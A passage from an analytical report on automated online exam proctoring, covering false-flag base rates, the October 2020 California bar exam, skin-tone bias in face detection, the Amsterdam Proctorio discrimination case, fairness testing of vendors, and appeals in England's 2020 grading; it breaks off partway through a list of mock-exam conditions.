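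Face recognition can reject the right person or accept the wrong one. Burgess and colleagues tested the publicly available model behind Examplify's check on four collections of photographs. It failed to match two pictures of the same person in 0.66% to 22% of comparisons. Even at the 0.66% rate, an honest candidate who goes through 30 independent checks in an exam has an 18% chance of failing at least one. Real failures probably cluster on the same people, because poor lighting, or a model that works less well on some skin tones, affects every check.

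While the candidate works, the software looks for particular events. Proctorio marks points in the video where a head turn could mean the candidate is reading something away from the screen, and stretches of sound that could be speech. Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues explain in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021) that Proctorio gives each type of event a weight and converts the weighted total into a suspicion level from 0 to 100. By default, a level up to 35 is low, 36 to 59 is medium, and 60 or more is high. The default settings give a resized browser window the same weight as a second face in the room.

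Proctorio also counts "abnormalities", which measure how far a candidate differs from the rest of the group, for example in how long they take or how they use the mouse. Some candidate will always be furthest from the average, even if nobody cheats.

The examiner receives the full recording with annotations, and a list of candidates in a suggested order for review. The examiner can change the weights that determine this order even after the exam, which reorders the list without any new evidence about what anyone did.

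### Why most flags can be wrong even if the software is good

Suppose 1,000 candidates sit an exam, 20 of them cheat, and the software flags 80% of the cheats and 10% of the honest candidates. These rates are assumptions, not measurements of any product.

The software flags 16 of the 20 cheats and 98 of the 980 honest candidates, so 16 of its 114 flags, or 14%, are correct. If the false flag rate is 20% instead of 10%, it flags 196 honest candidates, and only 16 of its 212 flags, or 8%, are correct.

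| Cheats among 1,000 candidates | False flag rate | Cheats flagged | Honest candidates flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 20 | 20% | 16 | 196 | 8% |
| 100 | 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 10 | 10% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

A flag raises the chance that a candidate in the first row cheated from 2% to 14%. But honest candidates outnumber cheats by 49 to one, so the small share of them that the software flags still makes up most of the list. An examiner who hears that the software "catches 80% of cheats" may easily conclude that a flagged candidate is 80% likely to have cheated.

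The last row implies a drawback to using proctoring as a deterrent. If cameras deter half of the people who would have cheated, each remaining flag is about half as likely to be correct.

False flags also add up over a degree. At a 10% false flag rate, an honest student who takes ten proctored exams has about a 65% chance of at least one flag, if the flags are independent.

Some institutions fix the number of reviews in advance. Bergmans and colleagues cite a recommendation from Eindhoven University of Technology that staff review the 20% of candidates with the highest suspicion levels. With 20 cheats among 1,000 candidates, that means 200 reviews, and at least 180 of them will be of honest people, however well the software ranks the candidates. This is a reasonable way to ration staff time, as long as nobody treats a place in the top fifth as evidence of cheating.

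### What happened when researchers knew who had cheated

To avoid the problem of not knowing who cheated, Bergmans and colleagues ran an experiment at the University of Twente, in the Netherlands, in which they paid 30 computer science students to take a specially written test under Proctorio. They asked six to cheat by methods of their own choice, five to act nervously but answer honestly, and the other 19 to behave as in a normal exam. Six staff members then reviewed the recordings without knowing who was in which group, although they could see what the software had marked.

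On its default settings, Proctorio did not put any students in the high suspicion band, either the six who cheated or the 24 honest ones, some of whom were nervous. The reviewers caught one of the cheaters and wrongly suspected one honest student. The two highest suspicion levels, 51 and 49, both went to honest students.

Some students had to restart, so there were 40 recordings, none of which reached the high band under the default settings. The researchers then tripled the weight on sound and switched on a flag for unusual sound levels, and nine recordings reached it. These came from three cheats and three honest students, or half of the cheats and one in eight of the rest. At those rates, an exam with 20 cheats among 1,000 candidates would produce about ten correct flags and 122 wrong ones. Even these rates overstate the software's accuracy, because the researchers had designed the settings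 with the cheats in mind. Three of the six cheats did not reach the top fifth under any combination of settings.

The software missed all six cheats in the test by Bergmans and colleagues, but six are too few to support their conclusion that its ability to detect cheating was very close to zero. Software that caught 40% of such students would still miss all six about one time in twenty, though software that caught 80% would almost never do so. The cheats were also unusually capable, and the researchers had asked them to concentrate on technical methods because an earlier informal trial suggested that Proctorio could hardly detect cheat sheets at all. Burgess and colleagues found ways around the security measures in all four products they examined.

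David Lux, a Proctorio spokesman, responded to the study by referring Motherboard to three others with larger and more varied samples. A bigger sample would help only if the researchers know who cheated, because otherwise they can count the flags but not the cheaters the software missed.

### Whether proctoring deters cheating

Most of the students at Twente believed that proctoring would prevent cheating, and that belief may matter more than whether it detects any. Some forms of cheating, such as working with a friend beside them, are so obvious on camera that none of the six tried them. Teachers are less sure. In a survey for *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023), 11 of the 26 educators who used such tools agreed that they reduce cheating and another 11 disagreed. They had even less confidence that the software would catch a cheat.

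Researchers usually look for deterrence by comparing scores with and without proctoring. Dendir and Maxwell (2020), in *Cheating in online courses*, used the introduction of webcam recording in two courses, in economics and geography, that otherwise stayed the same. Scores fell by 10 to 20% on average. Bergmans and colleagues review several other comparisons, with mixed results:

| Study | Design | Scores without proctoring |
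|---|---|---|
| Alessio and colleagues (2017) | 147 students in nine sections of an online course | 14% higher |
| Hylton and colleagues (2016) | Two groups, one with webcam proctoring | 3% higher |
| Vazquez and colleagues (2021), classroom course | Live proctor against none, three exams | 11.1%, 11.2% and 15.3% higher |
| Vazquez and colleagues (2021), online course | ProctorU against none, two exams | 5% and 0.8% higher |

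Unproctored students tend to score higher, but the size of the gap varies widely, and cheating is only one explanation. Hylton and colleagues attributed the small gap they found to anxiety in the proctored group. Woldeab and Brothen (2021), in *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring*, surveyed 237 students who had taken exams under Proctorio and found that they worried about wrongful flags. Unproctored students also took 30% longer in Hylton's experiment and twice as long in Alessio's, which is consistent with either looking up answers or working more calmly.

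In another experiment that Bergmans and colleagues describe, with 295 participants, 30% withdrew from the proctored test and 19% from the unproctored one. If the people who withdrew would have scored differently from those who stayed, comparing only the remaining scores could make the effect of proctoring look larger or smaller than it is.

Supervision probably deters some cheating, because a 15% gap seems too large for nerves alone to explain. The strongest evidence for this in Vazquez's study comes from the classroom course, where a proctor was in the room. All these studies predate chatbots that can write an exam answer in seconds. Students can now gain more by cheating in an unwatched exam, so the old gaps may understate how much cheating supervision prevents. None of the studies shows that a particular flag is correct.

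### The California bar exam of October 2020

California's October 2020 bar exam shows what flags can look like when the stakes are high. In July 2020 the state's Supreme Court directed the State Bar, which licenses lawyers, to hold the exam online. According to the State Bar's *October 2020 Bar Exam FAQs* (2020), candidates could not have a glass of water in the room, and common reasons for a violation notice included leaving the webcam's view, failing to keep the face centred in it, and letting a pet in.

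Cantil-Sakauye (2020), then California's chief justice, assured law school deans that people, not software, would judge candidates' integrity. She enclosed a letter in which Donna Hershkowitz, the State Bar's interim executive director, promised at least four independent layers of human review before any final finding against a candidate. ExamSoft's contractors would do two and the State Bar's own reviewers at least two.

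The State Bar of California confirmed in its news release on the results that 9,301 people took the exam, 8,920 of them online. The release does not cover flags. Tammy Campbell, a State Bar manager, gave that figure at a public committee meeting on 4 December, and spokespeople gave reporters the later ones. ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations* reports the full sequence:

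| Stage | Candidates | Share of online candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam online | 8,920 | 100% |
| Flagged for review | 3,190 | 35.8% |
| Sent a violation notice | 432 | 4.8% |
| Found in breach by 8 January 2021 | 47 | 0.5% |
| Still pending on 8 January 2021 | 6 | 0.1% |

The first review therefore cleared 2,758 people, or 86% of those flagged, and the State Bar later dropped another 379 cases. Even if all six pending cases ended in a breach, only 1.7% of flagged candidates would have broken a rule the State Bar enforced. That is far below the 14% in the made-up example.

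The 47 may not all have cheated, either. A State Bar spokeswoman told Bloomberg Tax (*California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test*, 2021) that the offences included leaving the camera's view, having an electronic device in the exam area, and having food or drink there. But the State Bar required clear and convincing evidence, so it may have cleared some people who did cheat. The counts also don't show how many of the 5,730 unflagged candidates cheated.

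In Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* (2021), Amy Nuñez, the State Bar's director of admissions, says that more than 3,000 flags "was not alarming" given the volume of applicants. Volume explains the number of flags but not the share, which was more than one candidate in three. That share is alarming at any size of exam, because it means either widespread rule-breaking or a false flag rate of about 35%, and the State Bar's own findings rule out widespread rule-breaking.

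Flags caused problems for candidates well before anyone made a finding. ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review* describes notices accusing people of having their eyes out of view at times, having missing audio, or being absent from their computers. Possible penalties ranged from a warning to a score of zero, and a breach could also count against a candidate in the character assessment that lawyers must pass. Reginald Dulaney, whose laptop crashed during the first essay, spent almost three hours on the phone seeking help from ExamSoft and the State Bar, and received a notice for using an electronic device. Another man, who was later exonerated, received a notice that he was "not present" during exams that he had completed, according to his lawyer, Erin Joyce.

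Other states also held online bar exams that October with ExamSoft's software and accused far fewer people. New York investigated 13 of 5,150 remote candidates, about one-nineteenth of California's rate of notices. Texas sent fewer than 20 notices to 1,116 candidates. Florida would not give a number, but its staff reviewed every flagged video before deciding which cases needed further inquiry. Californians are very unlikely to have cheated at 19 times the rate of New Yorkers. Greg Sarab, whose company Extegrity makes rival exam software, thought that some states had treated glances off-screen as harmless while others had not.

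### What reviewers see, and how a flag can sway them

A bar exam recording lasted nine and a half hours. Watching the recordings of all 3,190 flagged candidates once would have taken about 30,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 60 people from the exam until the end of December. Reviewers therefore had to rely on the marked passages. The Twente reviewers also relied on them. They had meant to watch some recordings in full, but found it so boring that all of them switched to clicking on the highlights.

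The software has more influence than it appears to, because it determines which people, and which minutes of their exams, a reviewer looks at. At Twente, staff planned only a spot check for anyone with a suspicion level of 20 or less, and one of the people who cheated scored 13.

The video is often poor. The Twente reviewers could see nothing below the chest, could not always recognise a student from the ID picture, and found the room scans blurred or incomplete. They had to interpret noise from outside and glances down at a question on paper. A reviewer who knows that the software has flagged a clip may mistake such a glance for looking at notes. Psychologists call this tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion automation bias.

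In the made-up example, suppose a reviewer examines the 114 flags and upholds 12 of the 16 correct ones and 5 of the 98 false ones. Then 12 of the 17 resulting accusations are right, or 71%. If the software's flag makes the reviewer a little more suspicious, and the reviewer upholds 20 of the false flags instead of 5, only 12 of 32 accusations are right, or 38%.

ExamSoft's chief executive, Sebastian Vos, told Bloomberg Tax that the human reviewer looks at recordings "blindly", without knowing what the AI found. That would be a good safeguard, but it is hard to reconcile with Hershkowitz's letter. In the letter, the software flags possible breaches for human reviewers to resolve, which they can't do without knowing about the flags. Perhaps ExamSoft's contractors worked blind and the State Bar's staff did not. It is also unclear whether the 3,190 were the software's raw output or what remained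 after the contractors' review. If the latter, the list had already been through two rounds of human checking when the State Bar cut it by 86%.

### The vendors' answer

Proctoring companies reply to complaints about accuracy by saying that people make the decisions. Proctorio told the senators that "our software does not make any determinations about breaches of exam integrity", and so cannot make inaccurate ones. Vos wrote in *Responding to Senators* that the people at the institution always make the final determination. ProctorU (2020) compared its tools to a smoke detector, which goes off and leaves a person to find out whether there is a fire or only burnt toast.

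California's experience partly supports them. Staff overrode the software in more than 98% of cases, so they did not simply accept its output. The difference between California and New York also suggests that an exam body's rules and reviewing habits matter at least as much as the software. Joyce claimed that the State Bar sent notices without anyone having reviewed the files. But the State Bar cut 3,190 cases to 432 before or while sending the notices, and says its staff did so by looking at the videos.

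Still, the answer does not address the senators' question about how accurate the monitoring is. Flagging an honest candidate is a mistake even if a person later corrects it, and the company can count such mistakes. The corrections also came late. Candidates learned in December that they were under suspicion over an exam they had taken in early October, and 379 of the 432 who received notices had their cases dropped.

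Live proctors can step in during the exam. ProctorU told the senators that trained people watched nearly 95% of its sessions live, and that a reminder to put a phone away often prevented a violation. A live proctor can also ask the candidate what a noise was, which a reviewer cannot do two months later, when the candidate may not remember.

But that depends on the proctors. When California tried a new vendor for its bar exam in February 2025, over 90% of the candidates who answered a survey reported at least one problem with proctors, and 95% reported a technical problem. Axios' *California bar exam's AI scandal sets stage for high-stakes retake* (2025) takes these figures from the State Bar's lawsuit against the vendor. The State Bar had an interest in making the failure look bad, but the failure itself was not in doubt. In its 2026 response to a state audit of that exam, the State Bar said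 it had since held two successful bar exams in person.

### Measuring flags before they count

The State Bar of California could have estimated its false flag rate before the October 2020 bar exam. It required every remote candidate to take a mock exam, partly to practise and partly to record a reference photograph. Hardly anybody has a reason to cheat in a mock exam, so nearly every flag on those recordings would have been false. Candidates are probably more careless when nothing is at stake, so the estimate would have been somewhat too high. But if the software had flagged a third of the recordings, the State Bar could have dropped the settings responsible or told candidates how to position their cameras.

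The mock would not have shown how many cheats the software misses. To measure that, an institution needs volunteers who cheat on purpose, as at Twente, preferably several dozen with ordinary technical skills.

During the real exam, the institution can test its reviewers by adding a random sample of unflagged recordings to their queue and removing the software's marks from every recording in it. The sample gives a rough count of the breaches the software missed. If reviewers uphold many more flagged cases when they can see the marks than when they cannot, the marks are influencing them. If they find breaches in unflagged recordings about as often as in flagged ones, the flags are no better than picking candidates at random.

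## Testing proctoring for unequal error

A false flag rate is an average, so it can hide differences between groups. Software that flags 10% of honest candidates overall may be flagging 8% of a group that makes up 90% of them and 28% of the remaining 10%.

Candidates go through several stages, from the face check to the flags to a person's decision, and groups can fare differently at each. Most studies measure only one of these stages, and a gap at one stage may not carry through to the next.

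Suppose the software flags 20% of honest dark-skinned candidates and 10% of other honest candidates, and all the extra flags come from failures to find a face. If reviewers see in the recordings that the candidates were at their desks, they will dismiss the extra flags and the gap will disappear. But if they uphold the same share of flags in both groups, they will wrongly accuse dark-skinned candidates at twice the rate of others.

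### Whether the software finds the right face

Proctorio says its face detection has no measurable bias, and outsiders have tested that claim on collections of photographs. Lucy Satheesan, a student and software researcher, noticed that the face-detection files in Proctorio's browser extension had the same names as files in OpenCV, a free image-analysis library. Motherboard's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces* reports that Satheesan found the model missed Black faces more than half the time. In 2023 the Dutch broadcaster RTL ran its own test because Proctorio would not share its external audit. PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023) reports that detection worked significantly worse on Black faces.

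Proctorio replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that FairFace, the photo collection behind such reports, contains children, cartoons and people hiding their faces, and no webcam images. This is a fair objection to the failure rate, which is almost certainly lower for candidates facing a laptop, but a weaker one to the gap between groups, because difficult pictures could produce a gap only if they were more common among the Black faces.

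For Examplify's identity check, Burgess and colleagues also broke down by race how often the model failed to match two pictures of the same person:

| Photo collection | Black | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH-II (government photographs) | 0.57% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| LFWA+ (everyday photographs) | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| VGGFace2 (pictures from image searches) | 20% | 13% | 14% |

Which racial group the model fails on more often depends on the photographs used to test it. It failed more often on White people than Black people in the government photographs, though failures were rare, and clearly more often on Black people in the pictures from image searches. Four other models all failed most often on Asian faces in MORPH-II, but three of them failed least often on Asian faces in LFWA+. A vendor could therefore pick a collection on which its product looks fair. The test also used racial labels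 instead of skin tone, and photographs instead of live exams.

In Examplify, candidates must pass the first match to start the exam. If they get three independent attempts, a 20% failure rate per attempt locks out 0.8% of them and a 13% rate locks out 0.2%. Retries make lockouts rarer, but they increase the ratio between the two rates from about 1.5 to more than 3.5. Real failures cluster on the same people, so more candidates would fail all three attempts than these figures suggest.

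A vendor can reduce lockouts by choosing a more lenient model, but the check then loses its purpose. VGG-Face, the model with the fewest wrong rejections, accepted a stranger as the candidate in 42% to 83% of comparisons.

Candidates who do get in may still have faced long delays. Amaya Ross, a student with dark skin, told the Mozilla Foundation that getting the software to detect her before a lab quiz took longer than the time allowed for the quiz. Restarts can also count against a candidate later. Duolingo, which runs a remote English test, says its security systems may review repeated restarts for signs of manipulation, although it considers them in context. Any product that removes candidates from the test when it stops detecting their faces will record more restarts for the people it detects badly.

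### From a missing face to a flag

The best evidence on flags comes from the University of Louisville in Kentucky. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues, 2022) uses the reports that Respondus Monitor gave instructors on 357 students, from one exam in each of four large science courses in autumn 2020. The researchers sorted the students by skin tone, using photographs taken at the start of the exam. Two raters who classified the same 40 photographs on a six-point scale agreed exactly only 47% of the time, so the researchers merged the scale into three groups.

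| Average per student | Darker skin (41) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam time with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| All flags | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| Exam time under a flag | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |

"Missing from frame" flags account for about four-fifths of the difference in flags between students with darker and lighter skin, so the gap seems to start with face detection. The gap carried through to the software's ratings of low, medium or high priority for review, with students with darker skin getting significantly more medium and high scores.

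To check whether those students behaved differently, the researchers watched the 298 recordings that the university still had. They found signs of cheating in 12, none of which showed a Black student. The software had put eight of the 12 in its lowest priority band, so it was missing likely cheats while flagging people who, as far as the researchers could see, had done nothing wrong. Students with darker or medium skin were somewhat more likely to have the light behind or beside them, but lighting did not predict flags across the whole group. If poor lighting causes a flag for a dark-skinned candidate but not for a light-skinned one, that is still a software error.

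The researchers concluded that women with darker skin fared worst. These women had 5.6 times as many flags as women with lighter skin, while the differences for men were mostly not significant. But the darker group had only 24 women and 17 men, and the software detected their faces for similar shares of the exam, 78% and 81%. Across all skin tones, women and men hardly differed. The evidence for a skin-tone gap is much stronger than the evidence that the gap is worse for women.

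These are average counts of flags, not shares of students flagged. One of the 12 suspected recordings had 57 flags, and one such recording would raise the average of a group of 41 by 1.4. The researchers used rank-based tests, which a few extreme cases cannot dominate, so the gap is real, though its size is uncertain.

The study does not cover accusations. Louisville instructors used the software as supporting evidence in three of the cases they reported formally, and never as their main evidence. Instructors told Yoder-Himes and colleagues that they often relied on it to spot cheating in cases they did not report. The results are also limited to one product as it was in 2020.

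### From a flag to a decision

Human reviewers can introduce a gap between groups that the software did not have. Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025), in *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, examined whether the backgrounds of proctors and test takers affected findings of rule violations. Gender and age had no effect, but nationality appeared to matter, and proctors were generally less likely to find violations by people of similar nationality to their own. Decisions based on AI signals may have been less prone to this than those based on human judgement alone, though the researchers wanted more research before relying on that result.

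Later that year, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, tested reviewers directly. All three work for Duolingo, whose test uses an AI model to detect copy-typing (typing out an answer from another source). They attached fake copy-typing alerts to 170 sessions in which nobody had found misconduct and put the sessions in the proctors' normal queue. They repeated the experiment with 170 other sessions after the company changed its guidelines. The new guidelines dropped "irregular typing patterns" as evidence and told proctors to uphold an alert only if they could see suspicious behaviour on the video.

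| Fake alerts that proctors upheld | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Western test takers | 32% | 13% |
| Chinese test takers | 82% | 29% |
| Indian test takers | 60% | 42% |
| All test takers | 50% | 29% |

The company estimates that its model wrongly flags about 1% of people who are not copying. If that rate were the same for every nationality, the model would wrongly flag 100 of 10,000 honest Chinese candidates and 100 of 10,000 honest Western candidates. Under the original guidelines, proctors would have upheld 82 of the alerts on the Chinese candidates and 32 of the alerts on the Western candidates, a bias that a test of the software alone would have missed.

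The nationality groups contained only 15 to 30 test takers each, so the percentages are imprecise. The two experiments took place more than five months apart, and something other than the guidelines may have changed. A real false alert may also look more convincing than a planted one. Still, the result reflects badly on the researchers' own employer, which makes it easier to believe. The stricter guidelines also had a drawback. Proctors' rejections of genuine alerts rose from 9% to 13%, and nobody knows how many of those alerts were correct.

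### Disabled and neurodivergent candidates

Software that flags looking away, moving or leaving the room is likely to flag some disabled people more often. An autistic candidate may make repetitive movements, and someone with a bowel condition may need the toilet. The evidence on disabled candidates is mostly testimony, with little measurement of error rates.

Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams*, interviewed 16 American students who had official exam accommodations, such as extra time, and had recently taken a monitored exam. Twelve reported anxiety or stress about exams in general. The students also feared that proctors or software would misread their behaviour, and monitoring themselves distracted them from the questions. This extra effort harms candidates even if they are never flagged. A test of proctoring that counts only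 flags would miss this harm, and might even count a candidate who sits rigidly still as a success.

Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and Kwapisz and colleagues do not claim they can, but the interviews do suggest what to measure. Every comparison should report results separately for candidates with accommodations, covering their exam scores as well as their flags. These candidates should also use their accommodations during the test, because Kwapisz and colleagues cite press reports of software throwing out a student for using a zoom function and of an exam delayed because nobody had told the proctoring service about a student's accommodations.

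### The Amsterdam case

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, took her exams from home in 2020–21. Before showing the questions, Proctorio checked through the webcam that someone was present. Pocornie said she regularly got messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", had to log in again during exams, and eventually worked with a lamp shining in her face.

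Pocornie complained to the university, which denied discrimination. The university asked Proctorio, which pointed to an outside investigation that had found nothing wrong. She then went to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which judges discrimination complaints but cannot make binding rulings. By July 2022, a member of parliament had put questions about the case to the education minister (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Van der Laan (D66)*, 2022).

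On 9 December 2022 the Institute ruled that Pocornie had shown enough for a presumption of discrimination. PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) describes the Institute's reasoning. Pocornie had no effective way to examine the software, and the EU's Court of Justice allows people in that position to rely on more general evidence. Research showed that face detection generally works less well on darker skin, and both sides agreed that the software had sometimes caused her trouble. The burden of proof then shifted to the university, which had not met it. Outsiders could not read the vendor's investigation, and the university's data did not adequately compare her with other students. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to produce more evidence.

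The university submitted a statistical report by one of its own professors. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, analysed the report for Pocornie's supporters and argued in its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) that the report did not prove the software was free of discrimination.

On 17 October 2023 the Institute accepted the university's evidence. Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023) quotes the Institute's finding that Pocornie "did not experience more problems during her exams than other students". The Institute attributed the slow check and the restart to other causes, such as a poor internet connection or her glasses. It added that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations.

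According to Proctorio's account of the log data in its *Response to RTL Nieuws*, Pocornie sat 15 exams and got into 14 of them within a minute. Getting into the other took two minutes, and the support chat recorded that her glasses were the problem.

The log does not show whether the software makes more errors for dark-skinned students. A candidate who has already put a lamp in front of her face passes quickly, and the log does not record the lamp. Fifteen exams are also far too few to reveal a difference in error rates. Suppose the software delays light-skinned students in 5% of exams and dark-skinned students in 10%. A record like Pocornie's, with at most one delay in 15 exams, would still be the most likely result for both groups, with a chance of 83% for a light-skinned student and 55% for a dark-skinned student.

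The university did lose on one point. It had waited seven months before dealing with her complaint, and the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination, according to *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’* in Ad Valvas, the university's independent newspaper. The university's own statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), describes the finding as a lack of "sufficient care". The university apologised and promised to review its complaints procedure and reconsider remote exams.

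The Institute did not criticise the university for failing to test the software in advance, because the university was under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on what Proctorio told it. A university buying the same software now could hardly use that excuse. Proctorio says it shares its audits with current and prospective customers, so a buyer can at least read them before signing. The buyer also needs a contract that gives it a record of every candidate's face checks, including failed ones, with the time, message and outcome of each. The Amsterdam university had to reconstruct its comparison after a complaint, long after the exams had ended.

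### A test to run before buying, and again in use

The buyer should follow the same candidates through every stage and compare the groups at each one:

| Stage | What to compare between groups | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | First checks failed, minutes lost, candidates locked out | Every attempt, its time, message and outcome |
| During the exam | Time with no face detected, interruptions | Detection log, connection log |
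| Flags | Honest candidates with at least one flag, by type of flag | Flags and the settings in force |
| Review | False flags that reviewers uphold | Each decision, its reason, and who made it |
| Outcome | Warnings, delayed results, findings of misconduct | Dates and results of every case |

The test should compare groups by skin tone and sex, separately and together, and by disability, nationality, and use of glasses, head coverings or cheap webcams. Universities do not normally hold most of these details and should not collect them from everyone, so it is better to recruit paid volunteers who agree to provide them. The volunteers sit a mock exam honestly, in their own rooms and with their usual accommodations, so that every flag is false.

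The number of volunteers depends on how small a difference the buyer wants to detect. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is:

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of candidates in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' false flag rates. The 7.84 corresponds to a test with a 5% chance of finding a difference when the groups do not differ, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference when the true rates are p₁ and p₂.

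Take a false flag rate that doubles from 10% to 20%. The bracket is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.25. Dividing by the squared difference, 0.01, gives 25, and multiplying by 7.84 gives 196 candidates per group. Rarer errors need many more:

| False flag rate in one group | Doubled rate in the other | Candidates needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 79 |
| 10% | 20% | 196 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
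| 2% | 4% | 1,137 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,313 |

At Louisville, with 41 students in one group and 129 in the other, a test would have had only about a 31% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 20%. The researchers found a gap because it was much bigger than that.

Recruiting equal groups greatly reduces the number of people needed. If the buyer uses ordinary candidates and one group makes up a tenth of them, it needs about 134 people from that group and 1,200 from the rest, compared with 392 in total for equal groups. At the $15 to $20 that Kwapisz and colleagues paid for an hour, 392 volunteers would cost about $6,000 to $8,000. If the buyer tests ten groups or characteristics at once and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. A stricter threshold corrects for this but requires about 330 people per group.

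Lockouts are probably too rare to test this way before a purchase, so the buyer has to count them across real exams. Testing reviewers is difficult because it requires many false flags. If the software flags 10% of honest candidates, it takes 4,320 honest candidates in each group to get 432 false flags. Experimenters can get the same number by planting fake alerts in finished sessions, as Duolingo did, but they must keep those alerts from affecting anyone's actual result.

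The buyer should decide before testing how large a gap in flag rates it will accept, because "no significant difference" does not mean the rates are equal. Suppose the software flags 20 of 200 candidates in one group and 24 of 200 in another. The difference is not significant, but the second group's true rate could still be about eight percentage points higher than the first's, or nearly double. If the buyer's limit is five points, the product has not passed, and the vendor can either pay for a larger test or fix the face detection and run the test again.

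## Setting up human review and appeals that work in time

Testing can show how many results a system is likely to get wrong, but someone must have the power to correct an individual result. In England in 2020, nobody had that power between June, when schools sent in their rankings, and results day in August.

### Who could change a grade before results day

Teachers had the most influence over individual students' grades, but they didn't know which grades the model would assign to their school. They could rank a student first without knowing whether first place would earn an A* or a B, and they had no further role after submitting the ranking.

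The exam boards had the next chance to review the grades. According to a privacy statement about the grading (Ofqual, 2020), their staff would examine the results for each subject, look at particular schools where appropriate, and investigate anything that seemed anomalous. A responsible officer at each board would then decide whether to sign off the awards. But an officer who doubted one student's grade had no better grade to replace it with. Ofqual had built no correction for outlier students into the process and left those cases to appeals.

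In one case from Ofqual's outlier analysis, a school entered 23 students for an A level. Its teachers estimated an A* for the best student and a B for the next. The model allotted the school two As and no A*s, so the best student dropped from an A* to an A and the second rose from a B to an A. The school had not inflated its estimates, which were slightly lower on average than the model's. Ofqual thought that giving the two students the same grade was probably inappropriate. The school's head of department could have quickly pointed this out, but nobody was due to ask until after the results were released.

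### What a student could appeal

Ofqual confirmed the appeal rules on 6 August, a week before the A-level results. According to Ofqual's *Appeal arrangements for AS, A levels and GCSEs* (2020), only a school or college could appeal, and only on two grounds. The first was a mistake, such as a school sending the wrong data or a board miscalculating a grade. The second was that the school's past results were a poor guide to 2020, for example because a boys' school had started admitting girls, a flood had spoiled one year's results, or a new head had improved the school. This ground also covered schools where the model had affected unusually strong or weak students.

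Students could not challenge their teacher-estimated grade or their place in the rank order. Ofqual's *Student guide to appeals and malpractice or maladministration complaints* (2020) gives two reasons: nobody was better placed than teachers to judge how a student would have done, and moving one student up the ranking would harm others, who would then need a chance to appeal too.

The first reason is fair, though a second teacher could at least have checked the evidence. The second is weaker than it looks, because Ofqual had also promised that no grade would go down on appeal. A board could have raised the grade of a student who had been ranked too low and left everyone else's alone, which would have made that school's results slightly more generous.

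Students depended on their school at every step of an appeal. After results day, they could ask to see their estimated grade and rank. If the school refused to appeal, students could ask for someone else there to reconsider.

Students who suspected prejudice could separately file a malpractice complaint, which had no appeal deadline. To succeed, they had to show "something specific or something surprising" that the school could not explain. In one of the guide's examples, a student has steady grades of 5 to 7 in three GCSE subjects, but the school estimates a 3 in mathematics and refuses to discuss it. In another, a student from an ethnic minority learns that most minority students in the class had low estimates. The exam board would look into both cases. But the second student found out only because classmates shared information on social media, and an investigation that gave the accused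 teacher a right to reply was unlikely to finish before universities had filled their places.

### What a successful appeal would have given

Ofqual also worked out which grade an outlier student should get after winning an appeal. The choice was usually obvious. When a possible outlier's calculated and teacher-estimated grades differed, they were one grade apart in 87% to 94% of cases, depending on the search method, so the teacher-estimated grade was the only alternative.

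Larger gaps between estimated and awarded grades were harder to resolve. Ofqual considered a hypothetical top student who received a B after teachers estimated an A*, at a school whose other estimates were mostly a grade too high. The A* might also have been a grade too high, in which case the right grade would be an A. Ofqual concluded that the student should get the A*, because the appeal would already have established that the model was unreliable for this student. It therefore made no sense to use the model's results for the school to choose the new grade.

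Ofqual proposed a different rule for students at the bottom of the ranking. Suppose a school usually has a few very weak students but none this year. Its two lowest-ranked students, both with an estimated grade of C, are given an E and a U to match the school's past results. Giving both a C would put them above stronger classmates whose D was reasonable. They would instead get the lower of their estimated grade and the grade of the next student above them, here a D.

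These rules were sensible, but the reversal on 17 August came before any board could apply them. The reversal gave a strong student at the top of the ranking the same grade as a successful appeal would have.

The switch to teachers' estimates left a different group without a remedy. The main complaint a student could now have was that the estimate was too low, but according to Ofqual's *Summary guidance on appeals, malpractice and maladministration complaints* (2020), the remaining grounds for appeal were errors in procedure or data. FE Week reported that students could still complain about bias.

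### The promise about mock exams

Ministers announced the mock exam part of the "triple lock" before there were any rules for it. Williamson had asked Ofqual only the day before to consider how an appeal could use a mock result, and the Department for Education's *Triple lock for students ahead of A level and GCSE results* left Ofqual to determine how and when schools could use one.

Ofqual published its conditions on Saturday 15 August. Dickens, in *Ofqual publishes criteria for 'valid' mock exam appeals*, lists all eight, and a mock had to meet every one:

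1. Students sat it under supervision, without seeing the questions first or correcting their answers later.
2. It was a past paper or one that teachers had modelled on past papers.
3. It covered a substantial part of the course, such as one full paper.
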